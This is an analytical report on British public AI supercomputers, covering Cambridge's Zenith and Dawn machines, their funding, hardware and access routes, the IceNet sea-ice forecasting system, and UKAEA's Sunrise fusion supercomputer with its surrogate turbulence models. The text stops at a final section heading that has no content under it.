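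Use of the wider AI Research Resource may have been very concentrated. *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, an article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, attributes 82% of "early supercomputing use" to five universities: Cambridge, Oxford and the three biggest research universities in London. The article gives no source for the figure and does not define "use", which could mean GPU hours, projects or registered users. For example, if 20 universities had one project each and five of those projects were huge, the same five universities could have 25% of the projects but 82% of the GPU hours.

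Varsity also doesn't specify which months counted as early, or whether the figure covers both Dawn and Isambard-AI. The programme was small before its full launch. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, a call for pilot projects, described Isambard-AI as having just 40 nodes, with 160 GPUs. Dawn's 400 or so early-access GPUs would have been most of the total, which might explain why Cambridge researchers, who already knew the staff and the system, used the programme heavily. It wouldn't explain why London did so well, or why Bristol, the host of Isambard-AI, is not among the five. UKRI could resolve this by publishing GPU hours by institution. Until then, the 82% is a reason to ask about access outside a few rich universities, but weak evidence that the programme was failing to provide it.

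Calleja also wanted government departments to use Dawn to work more efficiently. But the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* page lists only the Gateway and Rapid Access routes, whose three-month awards are too short for a daily service. The "public-sector AI services" that AMD includes among SAIL's purposes look like a second attempt at the same idea.

### Why Cambridge moved from Intel to AMD

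Calleja gave two reasons in 2024 for choosing Intel over Nvidia, and both apply equally well to AMD. The first was that programs written with oneAPI could run on Nvidia, Intel or AMD chips, whereas Calleja thought Nvidia was making its products more proprietary so that customers could not leave. The second was that relying on a single supplier was risky, including for security. Calleja proposed spending two-thirds of the national hardware budget on the market leader and one-third on building up alternatives. In 2025 Intel supplied about 16% of the GPUs in the AI Research Resource and Nvidia supplied the rest.

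When the government announced in January 2026 that Cambridge would get AMD chips, Narayan also cited diversity as a benefit, saying it would strengthen "computing resilience". That is the only documented reason that bears on the choice of supplier. The press release does not describe a tender, compare prices or explain why AMD was chosen over Nvidia or Intel.

The history of Intel's data-centre GPUs probably explains the move away from Intel. CRN's *Intel To Sunset First-Gen Max Series GPU* reports that the Max GPU reached the market about two years late, partly because of manufacturing problems. In March 2023, eight months before Dawn was announced, Intel cancelled the planned successor, Rialto Bridge. In *Accelerating Customer Results with Accelerated Computing*, Intel told customers to expect a different chip, Falcon Shores, in 2025. In May 2024 the trade site Serve The Home reported that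 Intel was supplying the Max GPU only to existing systems, and a source confirmed the main points to CRN. Intel's spokesperson did not address the report directly.

Falcon Shores never went on sale either. In January 2025 Michelle Holthaus, then Intel's interim co-chief executive, said the company would keep it as "an internal test chip only" (PC Gamer, *Intel nixes its next-gen AI GPU*). Intel turned to another design, Jaguar Shores. Fortune's *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025) traces the cancellations back to Falcon Bridge, a combined processor and GPU that Intel dropped when it found that customers wanted GPUs alone.

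When Cambridge needed new GPUs for 2026, the successors Intel had promised did not exist. Intel did have Gaudi 3, an AI chip from a separate line, but an executive at a company that sold Intel, AMD and Nvidia products told CRN that customers showed little interest in it. If Cambridge wanted an alternative to Nvidia from an established maker, AMD was the obvious choice. Nobody involved has publicly confirmed this reasoning, and price or delivery dates may have mattered just as much.

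The change of supplier was also less abrupt than some reports suggested. Cambridge built Zenith as a separate system, although Techzine's *DAWN supercomputer gets upgrade and swaps Intel for AMD* reported that the new chips would replace Intel's. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that Dawn was still running with about 1,024 Intel GPUs. A tracked copy of the government's page *AI Research Resource* (2026) named Dawn as Cambridge's machine on 17 July. A later version lists Zenith instead, though Intel remains on the list of partners. Neither version indicates whether Dawn has shut down.

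### What outlasted Intel's GPUs

Calleja told Data Center Dynamics that large scientific programs last about 30 years and hardware about four, so it makes sense to write programs that can move to new hardware. Dawn was the Cambridge machine in the national programme for little more than a year before Zenith replaced it on the government's page. Anyone who spent that year tuning code for Intel's GPUs had a short time to benefit from the work.

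The TOP500 entries for the two machines list the software used to get each Linpack score and show how much of that software came from the chip's maker. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the chip, and a maths library contains ready-made routines for common calculations. The Zenith entry is from TOP500's June 2026 list.

| Software | Dawn | Zenith |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Rocky Linux | Rocky Linux |
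| Compiler | Intel oneAPI | AMD's amdclang |
| Maths library | Intel oneMKL | AMD's rocBLAS |
| Communication between nodes | Intel MPI | Open MPI |

Only the operating system stayed the same. Cambridge replaced Intel's compiler and maths library with AMD's equivalents, and would presumably have to replace those if it left AMD. It could probably keep Open MPI, an open-source project that no chip company controls.

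Most parts of the partnership that lasted did not depend on Intel. The Research Computing Service kept its staff, who had experience running a national AI machine. Dell supplied the servers for both Dawn and Zenith. Zenith also kept StackHPC's cloud software, which had given researchers a single way to access Dawn and the department's other computers. The department had also designed its data centre for water cooling a decade earlier, before its servers needed it.

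The scientific programs are a harder case. If Calleja is right about oneAPI, the lab's work on CASTEP should be usable on AMD's chips after further tuning, and it can still run on Aurora. The lab's pages report no tests on AMD hardware, so the main practical benefit of choosing an open standard remains unproven at Cambridge. SAIL could run those tests cheaply, since the code, the engineers and both kinds of GPU have been in the same department.

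AMD is less likely than Intel to abandon its data-centre GPUs. CRN reported in 2024 that AMD expected $4 billion in revenue from them that year, while Intel hoped for a little over $500 million from Gaudi 3 over six months. But AMD will replace each GPU with a newer one every year or two, and Cambridge may one day choose another supplier. A physicist can usually adapt a program to new hardware in a few months. A hospital would also have to retest its diagnostic tools, so SAIL's users need an agreement on who will do and pay for that work when the hardware changes.

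## Zenith, the supercomputer launched with the lab

Unlike SAIL, Zenith already exists, and researchers have been running jobs on it since August 2026.

### What one node can hold

According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, a Zenith node has eight AMD MI355X GPUs and two ordinary AMD processors with 64 cores each. A core is the part of a processor that works through one stream of instructions. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of its own memory, for a total of 2,304 gigabytes of GPU memory per node.

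A node can only run models whose parameters, or internal numbers, fit in its memory. It has room for about 1.15 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 2.3 trillion at 8 bits, or 4.6 trillion at 4 bits. The practical limits are somewhat lower because the GPUs also have to store the text they are working on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters and at 8 bits would fit on three of the node's eight GPUs. A node of Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, has about 850 gigabytes of memory, part of which belongs to its ordinary processors.

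Memory speed also limits how fast a language model can write. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPUs have to read every parameter the model uses. A node's GPUs can together read 64 terabytes per second. A trillion parameters at 16 bits occupy 2 terabytes, so a model that used all of them for each token could give a single user at most 32 tokens per second. One reading of the parameters can serve many users at once. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster.

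Training needs far more memory than running a finished model. With the usual method, the GPUs store about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A node can therefore train a model of at most 144 billion parameters, or perhaps 100 billion after leaving room for intermediate results.

Training a model of that size on one node would take too long, though. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and that a model needs at least 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need at least 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU ran at 1 petaflop, or 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, one node would take nearly five years. Seventy-two nodes would take about 24 days if the network didn't slow them down. Zenith's network has links of 400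 gigabits per second, twice as fast as Dawn's.

### £36 million from two programmes

The government announced £36 million for Zenith on 26 January 2026. Varsity reported that £16 million came from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. DSIT's money was for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). UKRI's was very probably for a separate programme, the National Compute Resource (NCR), which serves researchers in every field, including those who have never used a supercomputer.

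UKRI's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* announced £76 million for four NCR machines at four universities. Two use GPUs, and the other two use only ordinary processors, which suit many older simulation programs better. ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research* and the University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* give the other three universities' shares of the funding.

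| University | Machine | Main chips | Share of the £76 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | Baskerville | GPUs | £18 million |
| Cambridge | Zenith | GPUs | About £19 million, by subtraction |
| Edinburgh | Cirrus (expansion) | Ordinary processors | £19.5 million |
| University College London | Charger | Ordinary processors | £19.5 million |

The £19 million left for Cambridge is close enough to Varsity's £20 million that the two are almost certainly the same money, so it would be wrong to add the £76 million to the £36 million. Cambridge also asks Zenith's users to credit grants from both programmes in their papers.

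The £36 million may not all have gone on hardware, because the NCR money covers both equipment and five years of expert support, up to 2031. UKRI also plans centres to train new users. In April 2026 it brought two existing machines into the programme, Isambard 3 in Bristol and Mary Coombs at the Hartree Centre, a national computing laboratory.

Sharing one machine between the programmes makes technical sense. NCR users are more likely to run simulations at 64-bit precision, while most AIRR users train or run AI models at lower precision, and the MI355X is reasonably fast at both. A shared machine also suits projects that combine the two, such as training a model on the results of a simulation, because the data doesn't have to be moved.

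### An upgrade of Dawn and a new machine

People have called Zenith both an upgrade of Dawn and a new supercomputer. The confusion began with the government's press release, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, in which Tariq Hussain of Dell spoke of integrating the new servers "into the DAWN supercomputer". The same release also promised a new NCR supercomputer at Cambridge. In June, National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* called Zenith the upgraded version of Dawn, while Cambridge University Hospitals wrote that it "replaces" Dawn.

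Zenith is new hardware, with its own GPUs, processors and network. The University of Cambridge describes Zenith and Dawn as two systems. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Dawn kept its own place on the TOP500 in November 2026, at 117th.

Zenith has more or less replaced Dawn as a public service. On 15 October 2026, UKRI removed Dawn from the list of machines that applicants could request and added Zenith. Dawn users would find much of Zenith familiar, because both machines share a login system and storage with Cambridge's other research computers. "Upgrade" fairly describes the change in the national programme's capacity at Cambridge.

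### Working out the number of GPUs

Neither Cambridge nor its funders have published the number of GPUs in Zenith, but the number used in its Linpack test can be calculated from its TOP500 entry. TOP500 lists 156,672 "cores" for Zenith, counting both CPU cores and the GPUs' compute units, the blocks of circuits that do their arithmetic. Each node has 128 CPU cores and eight MI355X GPUs with 256 compute units each, for a total of 2,176. Dividing 156,672 by 2,176 gives exactly 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs.

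This is an inference, but other figures in the entry support it. The theoretical speed of 576 GPUs at 64 bits is 45.3 petaflops, and TOP500 lists 46.16 for the whole system. The ordinary processors would account for most of the difference. The size of the test problem also fits. Linpack stores its equations as a square grid of numbers. Zenith's grid was 4,644,864 numbers wide and, at eight bytes per number, took up 173 terabytes. The 576 GPUs have 178 terabytes of memory (converted from the binary gigabytes in Cambridge's guide, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones), and operators usually choose a grid that nearly fills the memory.

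However, Zenith may have more than 72 nodes, because a Linpack run can leave some out. For example, the same arithmetic on TOP500's entry for Isambard-AI gives 1,260 nodes, but that machine has 1,362. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, also gives 1,260 as the number used in that run. Sunrise, the fusion machine, has the same core count and Linpack score as Zenith, so both entries may come from one test. The calculations below use 576 GPUs, which is best read as a minimum.

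If 576 is the total, the public paid £62,500 per GPU, including each one's share of the servers, network and support.

In June 2026 Zenith ranked 68th in the world on the TOP500 list. It has probably slipped only a few places since, as TOP500 counted just 27 new systems in the November list, the fewest ever, and Dawn fell by six places. AMD says that Zenith and Sunrise were the first MI355X machines on the list. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that Lux, a larger machine AMD is developing with the US Department of Energy, entered in November at 14th with the same GPU. At Zenith's speed per GPU, Lux would need about 3,600 GPUs to rank where it does, one place above Isambard-AI.

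### "Six times more powerful"

The government promised to increase AIRR capacity at Cambridge sixfold, and the University of Cambridge announced that its supercomputer would become "six times more powerful". Neither specified how this was measured, so the table shows the increase by several measures. The 16-bit figure for Dawn is based on Intel's rating of about 0.83 petaflops per GPU.

| Measure | Dawn | Zenith | Zenith divided by Dawn |
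|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 1,024 | 576 | 0.6 |
| Theoretical speed at 64 bits | 53.85 petaflops | 46.16 petaflops | 0.9 |
| Linpack score at 64 bits | 19.46 petaflops | 34.77 petaflops | 1.8 |
| Theoretical speed at 16 bits | 0.85 exaflops | 1.4 exaflops | 1.7 |

Zenith's theoretical speed at 64 bits is lower than Dawn's, but it did better on the Linpack benchmark because it reached 75% of its theoretical speed, about twice the share Dawn reached. At 16 bits, Zenith is less than twice as fast as Dawn.

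Comparing single chips under different conditions does give a factor of six. An MI355X does about 5 petaflops at 8 bits, or at 16 bits with sparsity, which is six times what Intel's GPU does at 16 bits without sparsity. National Technology News attributes the claim to the companies and applies it to the chips, so someone may have compared the chips this way and others then applied the result to the whole machine. This is a guess, and the claim could have another source, such as a speed test on a real AI model.

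Zenith could also be much larger than its Linpack run suggests, but £36 million seems too little to pay for that. To be six times as fast as Dawn at 16-bit precision, it would need about 2,000 GPUs, or 1,700 if the government counted Dawn's own speed towards the new total. Even with 1,700 GPUs, the budget would come to about £21,000 per GPU, including servers, network and support.

Some programs may well run six times faster on Zenith, especially if they never ran well on Intel's chips or needed more memory than Dawn's GPUs had. That speedup would matter more to their users than any figure in the table. Cambridge could support the claim by publishing how long a few common AI programs take on each machine.

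### "The UK's largest AI-for-science platform"

At the launch, the University of Cambridge called Zenith the UK's largest "AI-for-science platform", designed to bring the simulation and AI communities together on one machine. In a note on the university's *Zenith* page, the Research Computing Service makes the same claim and adds that Zenith brings the two communities together "uniquely".

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, more than nine times as many as Zenith used for Linpack, and its Linpack score of 216.5 petaflops is 6.2 times Zenith's. At 8 bits, it is only about 3.6 times as fast. Its designers rate it at 21 exaflops, or 3.9 petaflops per GPU, a speed that Nvidia's chip reaches only with sparsity. Zenith's 576 GPUs would have 5.8 exaflops, also with sparsity. Zenith's GPUs are faster individually, averaging 60 teraflops each on Linpack against 43 for Isambard-AI's.

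UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* calls Isambard-AI the country's most powerful public computing facility and Zenith the country's largest AI-for-science platform. Both can be true only if "AI-for-science platform" excludes Isambard-AI, which also runs scientific AI projects and is several times as fast as Zenith in 64-bit arithmetic. The university's longer wording suggests the narrower claim that Zenith is the largest British machine designed from the start for both communities to share. That may be right, but it depends on what the designers of each machine intended and gives little idea of Zenith's size.

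AMD did not repeat the claim in its SAIL announcement, though it would have had good reason to. It mentioned only a "recent expansion" of the AI Research Resource at Cambridge that includes Zenith.

The government is far from its target of 420 "AI exaflops" of public capacity by 2030. Zenith provides 1.4% of that if officials count it the way they appear to have counted Isambard-AI.

### From funding to first users

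The launch followed 18 months of work, so planning began around the end of 2024, a year before the government announced the money. The January press release promised the extra computing power "as early as Spring 2026". At least 72 nodes were working by June, the month of the launch, and early access began in August.

At first, users needed an invitation. In October, less than nine months after the funding announcement, UKRI opened Zenith to general applications by adding it to its two standing application routes. Cambridge and its funders moved much faster than they had with Dawn, which took 20 months, even though researchers had no access to Zenith in spring.

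Zenith was due to enter full production service in the last quarter of 2026. In late November, Cambridge's guide still described it as newly launched and gave no date for the end of early access. Early access may make little difference to applicants, since UKRI is already awarding time. It would matter more to a hospital or company that needed a reliable service, because operators often change software and restart nodes at short notice while a system is new.

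DSIT's closure does not seem to have interrupted any of this. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has taken over AIRR, and its staff assess applications with UKRI staff.

### Getting time on Zenith

Researchers apply to UKRI for time on Zenith and can choose Isambard-AI instead. A small company that wants to train a language model for legal documents before putting a product on the market, for example, could use the Rapid Access route, which offers 20,000 GPU hours over three months. UKRI aims to review applications every week and give successful companies access within two weeks.

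Three months have about 2,190 hours, so the award equals nine GPUs running continuously for that period, or slightly more than one node. By the rule of thumb above, at 40% of peak speed, that is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. Few small companies have that much good legal text, and most would do better to adapt an existing model, which takes a small fraction of the GPU time and leaves plenty for experiments.

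Using up the hours takes some planning. If the company ran one node for ten hours every weekday, it would use about 5,200 GPU hours, roughly a quarter of the award. It could instead prepare its data and code on a few GPUs and then run eight nodes continuously for nearly two weeks. Extensions are rare, but a company that has used more than 90% of its hours and still has time left on the project can ask once for another 50%.

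UKRI offers the same number of GPU hours on Zenith and Isambard-AI, but the hours on Zenith can provide more computing. At 16 bits, an MI355X has about two and a half times the theoretical speed of the Nvidia GPU in Isambard-AI, and three times its memory. A company whose code runs well on AMD's chips would get considerably more computing from Zenith. A company that first needs to spend weeks fixing its code could easily lose that advantage, since the three months start when the award does.

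UKRI awards time on the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours, partly by lot. Every two weeks, it sorts the applications into three tiers. It gives time to the top tier first, favouring people who have never used AIRR, and partly draws lots if there isn't enough for everyone. Some of the middle tier may get any remaining time, again partly by lot. Applicants who miss out have to apply again. Drawing lots is reasonable for small awards because it saves reviewers the effort of ranking applications of almost equal merit.

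Companies that use Gateway must also cover part of a project's cost. For a small company, the computing can make up at most 70% of the eligible costs of industrial research and 45% of those of experimental development. If a GPU hour counted as £2, for example, a full award would be worth £20,000. The company would then have to show at least £8,600 of its own spending for industrial research or £24,400 for experimental development. Staff salaries could easily account for either amount.

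The programme's largest awards have not included time on Zenith, as the UK government restricted them to Isambard-AI in its summer 2026 call. A single award of the maximum 1.4 million GPU hours, spread over a year, would occupy more than a quarter of Zenith's 576 GPUs.

Even with small awards, Zenith could fill up quickly. In three months its 576 GPUs provide 1.26 million GPU hours, enough for 63 Rapid Access awards if it did nothing else. But it also has to serve NCR users. UKRI's *Applying to use high performance computing services*, published before the new machines opened, says the agency was still working out how people would apply for NCR time. If the two programmes split Zenith in proportion to what they paid, AIRR would have room for only 28 such awards at once.

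According to Salmon, the consultants London Economics evaluated AIRR's first phase and found that capacity had been sufficient but demand was starting to catch up with it. A main cause was the government's Sovereign AI fund, which gives computing time to the start-ups it invests in. The evaluation also counted 414 projects from 43 universities. This suggests that access was wider than Varsity's figure of 82% for five universities implies, though projects can differ hugely in size.

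Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated the UK's total demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, using Nvidia's H100 as the standard, and predicted 1.1 trillion by 2031. Thirty-three billion hours would require 3.8 million GPUs running all year. Salmon also cites an estimate that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand for advanced computing. Fifteen percent of 3.8 million is more than 500,000 GPUs, but Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith have about 7,000 between them. The two estimates must use very different definitions of demand, so they are weak evidence for how many more machines like Zenith the country needs.

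### IceNet and Arctic sea ice

IceNet, an AI system that forecasts Arctic sea ice, was the most prominent scientific project at Zenith's launch apart from the cancer work. Scott Hosking presented it. He leads environmental forecasting at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, which is working on IceNet with the British Antarctic Survey and the Arctic University of Norway. Ship crews use such forecasts to plan safe routes, and conservationists use them to predict where animals will migrate.

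Conventional forecasts simulate the physics of the ocean, ice and atmosphere step by step. They work well for a few weeks, but small errors grow, and after that the forecasts are often no more accurate than simple statistical methods. IceNet, which Tom Andersson, Hosking and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2021, learns from past patterns instead. Its inputs are maps of monthly averages, including recent ice cover, air temperature and winds. It divides the Arctic into squares 25 kilometres wide and, for each square and each of the next six months, estimates the probability of open water, partial ice or nearly complete ice.

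The 2021 version is an ensemble of 25 neural networks that differ only in their random starting values. Each network shrinks the maps in stages to pick up large-scale patterns, then enlarges them to locate the edge of the ice. IceNet averages the networks' forecasts, so its probabilities reflect the uncertainty where the networks disagree.

The main obstacle was a shortage of data. Continuous satellite records of sea ice go back only to the late 1970s, which gives a few hundred monthly maps, far too few to train a large network from scratch. The researchers therefore trained IceNet first on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100, then adjusted it with real observations. They tested it on later years not used in training.

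IceNet was nearly 95% accurate at predicting two months ahead whether a grid square would have at least 15% ice cover. That figure overstates its skill, because many squares are almost always frozen or almost always open in a given month. The difficult squares are near the ice edge, so a comparison with SEAS5, the leading European physics-based system, is a better guide. IceNet was more accurate than SEAS5 at two months and beyond, but not at one month, where SEAS5 benefits from data on the latest state of the ice. IceNet produces a forecast in seconds on a single GPU.

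According to the university's account of the launch, retraining IceNet on Zenith has further improved its accuracy. The account includes no figures for the improvement or details of what changed in the retraining. The researchers might have added recent years of data, used finer maps or enlarged the networks, and any of these could also improve the forecasts on another machine.

Zenith probably sped up the training. Each of the original networks is small enough to train on one GPU, so a team could train all 25 at once on just over three nodes and try several new designs in the time that one used to take. The retraining took place before early access opened in August, so the team was among the first to use the machine. A useful test would compare the old version, the new version and SEAS5 on the same years, none of them used in training, month by month and near the ice edge.

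## Sunrise, the fusion supercomputer

Sunrise has the same design as Zenith but is only for research on fusion power. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero is paying £45 million for it. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) owns it, and the University of Cambridge helped design it and operates it. At full load it draws 1.4 megawatts, about as much electricity as 4,500 British homes use.

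Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases energy. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma away from its walls. UKAEA runs one, MAST Upgrade, at Culham in Oxfordshire, and Britain's STEP programme aims to demonstrate fusion energy in the 2040s. Rob Akers, UKAEA's director for computing programmes, explained in Computer Weekly's *Sunrise, a supercomputer for nuclear fusion research* that UKAEA wants a supercomputer so it can rely less on designing by building and testing, which is slow and expensive.

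### Where Sunrise is

TOP500 lists Sunrise in Culham, but UKAEA's contracts suggest that the machine is somewhere else. In February 2026 UKAEA awarded Dell £8.4 million to host IT equipment "off-site" from April 2026 to May 2029 (UKAEA, 2026). The award doesn't name Sunrise, but UKAEA's *STRIDE* (2026) gives its title as "STRIDE - Phase 1 Facility Hardware and Hosting Service". STRIDE is the programme for an AI data centre at Culham, for which UKAEA hired advisers (UKAEA, *Commercial Advisory Services for STRIDE Programme*, 2025). UKAEA also calls Sunrise the first phase of computing for Culham, so the hosted equipment is very probably Sunrise.

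The electricity bill fits too. According to Stotles' *Power Costs*, a tender-tracking site's copy of a procurement notice, UKAEA bought its Phase 1 hardware through an agreement with Cambridge and expects to pay £8.1 million for 36 months of power. At full load, Sunrise would use 36.8 million kilowatt-hours in that time, which works out at 22p per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary price for a British business. The notice gives the supplier as "Equnix Inc", presumably a misspelling of Equinix, an American company that rents out data-centre space.

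Sunrise therefore probably stands in a rented hall in a town that UKAEA has not named. Hosting and power together cost £16.5 million, more than a third of the £45 million, and UKAEA has not said whether the £45 million covers them.

It is also unclear whether anyone is using the machine yet. In March 2026 the UK government's *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* set June as the target for operation. Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* gave October. On 10 June AMD described Sunrise as still under construction. Since then UKAEA has published plans for the machine but has not announced that it is in service, and UKAEA's web page on Sunrise still invites enquiries about "potential future use".

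### GPUs and Intel processors

UKAEA's *SUNRISE* lists 672 GPUs in servers of eight, which makes 84 nodes. The GPUs are MI355X chips, the same as Zenith's. The £45 million comes to about £67,000 per GPU, slightly more than for Zenith, but Sunrise also has a separate cluster of 192 nodes without GPUs. Each has two 56-core Intel processors, for a total of 21,504 cores.

UKAEA has not publicly explained why it wants the Intel cluster, but fusion software is a good reason to have one. Many of the programs are decades old and were written for ordinary processors. Moving one to GPUs can mean rewriting its core and then checking the new results against years of old ones.

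Some calculations are also poorly suited to GPUs. A GPU is fast when thousands of its circuits perform the same operation at once. In a program that follows individual neutrons through a reactor wall, one neutron bounces off an atom while the next flies straight through. The circuits then need to perform different operations, and those that finish early have to wait for the others.

The Intel processors' unusually fast built-in memory helps with another common task, solving huge sets of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. The program does only about two operations on each coefficient it fetches, which takes up 12 bytes including a label for its position. A processor that reads a terabyte per second, roughly the speed of this memory, can therefore do about 170 billion operations per second, however fast its circuits are. With normal server memory, it would do about a third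 of that. The GPUs' memory is faster still, so the Intel cluster makes most sense for programs that nobody has moved to GPUs yet.

The TOP500 entries don't match this hardware. In June 2026 Sunrise ranked 67th, one place above Zenith, and both had the same core count, theoretical peak and Linpack score of 34.77 petaflops. Those figures correspond to 72 GPU nodes, 12 fewer than Sunrise has. Two Linpack runs rarely agree to four digits, and AMD had called Sunrise unfinished less than two weeks before the list came out. Most likely, engineers tested 72 nodes once and entered the result for both machines. Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new TOP500 systems* treats both entries as parts of Zenith.

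If the engineers used Sunrise's nodes for the test, the score would not reflect how many GPUs Zenith has. At the same speed per node, Sunrise's 84 nodes would together score about 40.6 petaflops.

### The headline of 6.76 exaflops

UKAEA and the government advertise "up to 6.76 Exaflops of AI-accelerated modelling" without stating the numerical precision. That is 10.06 petaflops for each of the 672 GPUs, which matches AMD's peak speed for the chip both at 4 bits and at 8 bits with sparsity. Computer Weekly reported about 6 exaflops at 8 bits, which makes the 8-bit reading more likely. The speeds in the table are AMD's peak speeds for one chip multiplied by 672.

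| Precision | Sunrise's theoretical peak | Typical fusion work |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 52.8 petaflops | Detailed physical simulation |
| 32 bits | 105.7 petaflops | Training networks that need fairly exact numbers |
| 16 bits | 1.7 exaflops | Most other training |
| 8 bits | 3.4 exaflops | Running language models |
| 4 bits, or 8 bits with sparsity | 6.76 exaflops | Running models that tolerate very rough numbers |

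Sunrise's speed for 64-bit simulation is 52.8 petaflops, less than 1% of the headline figure. Akers told Computer Weekly that UKAEA can't give up 64-bit precision, because simulations that step forward in time must not drift and have to preserve certain physical quantities. Energy is one example. Numbers stored in 32 bits are accurate to about one part in ten million. If a simulation lost that fraction of its energy to rounding at each of a million steps, it would lose about 10% in total, and its plasma would cool for no physical reason. At 64 bits, the rounding loss would be far too small to notice.

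The 8-bit figure matters for a different project, UKAEA's plan to build specialised language models that extract information from documents it has collected over many decades. UKAEA plans to combine this information with experimental data from MAST.

The government and UKAEA expect Sunrise to become the most powerful supercomputer dedicated to fusion. That is plausible even in 64-bit arithmetic, since the machine that NEC built for two Japanese fusion institutes in 2025 peaks at about 40 petaflops. Isambard-AI is several times as fast as Sunrise, but it serves every field.

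### A neural network in place of a turbulence simulation

Turbulence in a plasma consists of small swirls that carry heat from the hot centre to the edge. The faster the heat escapes, the larger a power plant has to be or the more heating it needs, so designers need to know how much turbulence a design will produce.

The first step is to simulate the plasma. A full description gives the number of particles at each position and velocity, which takes six dimensions, three for each. Charged particles circle magnetic field lines very quickly, and physicists average over that motion to remove one dimension. With 100 grid points in each of the remaining five, the simulation has to store 10 billion numbers, or 80 gigabytes at 64 bits each, and update them at every step until the flow of heat settles down. The result covers one small region of plasma with one set of temperatures, densities and magnetic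 fields.

A designer might need the heat flow at ten places in the plasma, at a thousand moments, for a hundred designs, which would require a million simulations. If each took 100 GPU hours, Sunrise would take 17 years to run them all.

In the second step, researchers run far fewer simulations, perhaps a thousand with widely varied settings, which would occupy all of Sunrise's GPUs for six days. They then train a neural network to predict the heat flow from the settings, holding back some of the simulations to test it. Finally, designers use the network, which predicts the heat flow in a fraction of a second, and run the full simulation only on the designs that look best. Akers calls such networks "surrogate" models and says they can run on a laptop.

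In a 2024 paper in *Nuclear Fusion*, Vignesh Gopakumar, Stanislas Pamela and colleagues at UKAEA and elsewhere trained a neural network on simulations of blobs of plasma drifting outwards. The network ran about a million times faster than the simulation, and its typical error was well under 1% of the range of the data. However, the simulations used simplified physics, and the network makes long forecasts by feeding its own output back in, so small errors can build up.

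Fabian Paischer, Gianluca Galletti and colleagues in Austria developed GyroSwin with UKAEA scientists in 2025 to simulate turbulence itself. It predicts how the whole five-dimensional grid changes, as well as the heat flow, so physicists can check whether the swirls look right. It cut the computing needed for a simulation about a thousandfold and estimated heat flow better than the simplified models that designers commonly use. Its errors grew when the settings were outside its training range.

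A more serious limit for STEP is that GyroSwin's training simulations left out ripples in the magnetic field. UKAEA's own simulations suggest that turbulence involving such ripples would carry much of the heat in STEP, so this version of GyroSwin would model the wrong kind of turbulence. Researchers could fix this by training it on more complete simulations. These need much more computing power, and running them may be one of the best uses of Sunrise's 64-bit speed.

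Similarly, networks trained on experimental data from one tokamak can predict poorly on another. In September 2026, UKAEA and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory signed a declaration of intent to explore linking Sunrise with Princeton's computing platform, STELLAR-AI (UKAEA, *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*, 2026). The two organisations would train the same models on data from MAST Upgrade and Princeton's NSTX-U. Both are compact spherical tokamaks, shaped more like a cored apple than a ring doughnut.

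MAST Upgrade and NSTX-U are similar, which makes their data easy to combine, but it also means that success on both would be modest evidence about a full-size power plant. A good first test would be to train a model on MAST Upgrade alone and publish its predictions for NSTX-U before looking at the NSTX-U results. Akers wants to use simulation to extend the data into conditions that neither machine has reached. That is probably unavoidable for a plant that doesn't exist yet, but any errors in the simulation would carry over into the network.

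UKAEA's larger ambition is a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a fusion machine that researchers keep up to date with experimental data. In a power plant, heat, radiation, electromagnetic forces and the weight of the structure all affect one another, and Akers worries most about surprises from these interactions. Fast networks would make it practical to model everything together. But if a network is trained on one part alone, its training data may not include the conditions that the other parts create, so it is most likely to be wrong about the same surprises.

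### Materials and tritium

Tritium is scarce, and half of any supply decays in about 12 years. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn roughly 56 kilograms a year, more than the world's entire civilian stock, so the plant has to make its own. Fusion releases neutrons, and a neutron that hits lithium in a blanket around the plasma can produce tritium. Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add materials that release extra neutrons. UKAEA's LIBRTI programme studies this process and will use Sunrise. The simulations follow huge numbers of individual neutrons, and the Intel cluster may be useful for this.

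The same neutrons damage the plant by knocking atoms in its steel out of place. No existing facility can expose steel to as many fusion neutrons as a power plant would over its lifetime, so engineers rely heavily on simulation. They can calculate the forces between a few hundred atoms very accurately, train a neural network on the results, and use it to simulate millions of atoms.

### The AI Growth Zone at Culham

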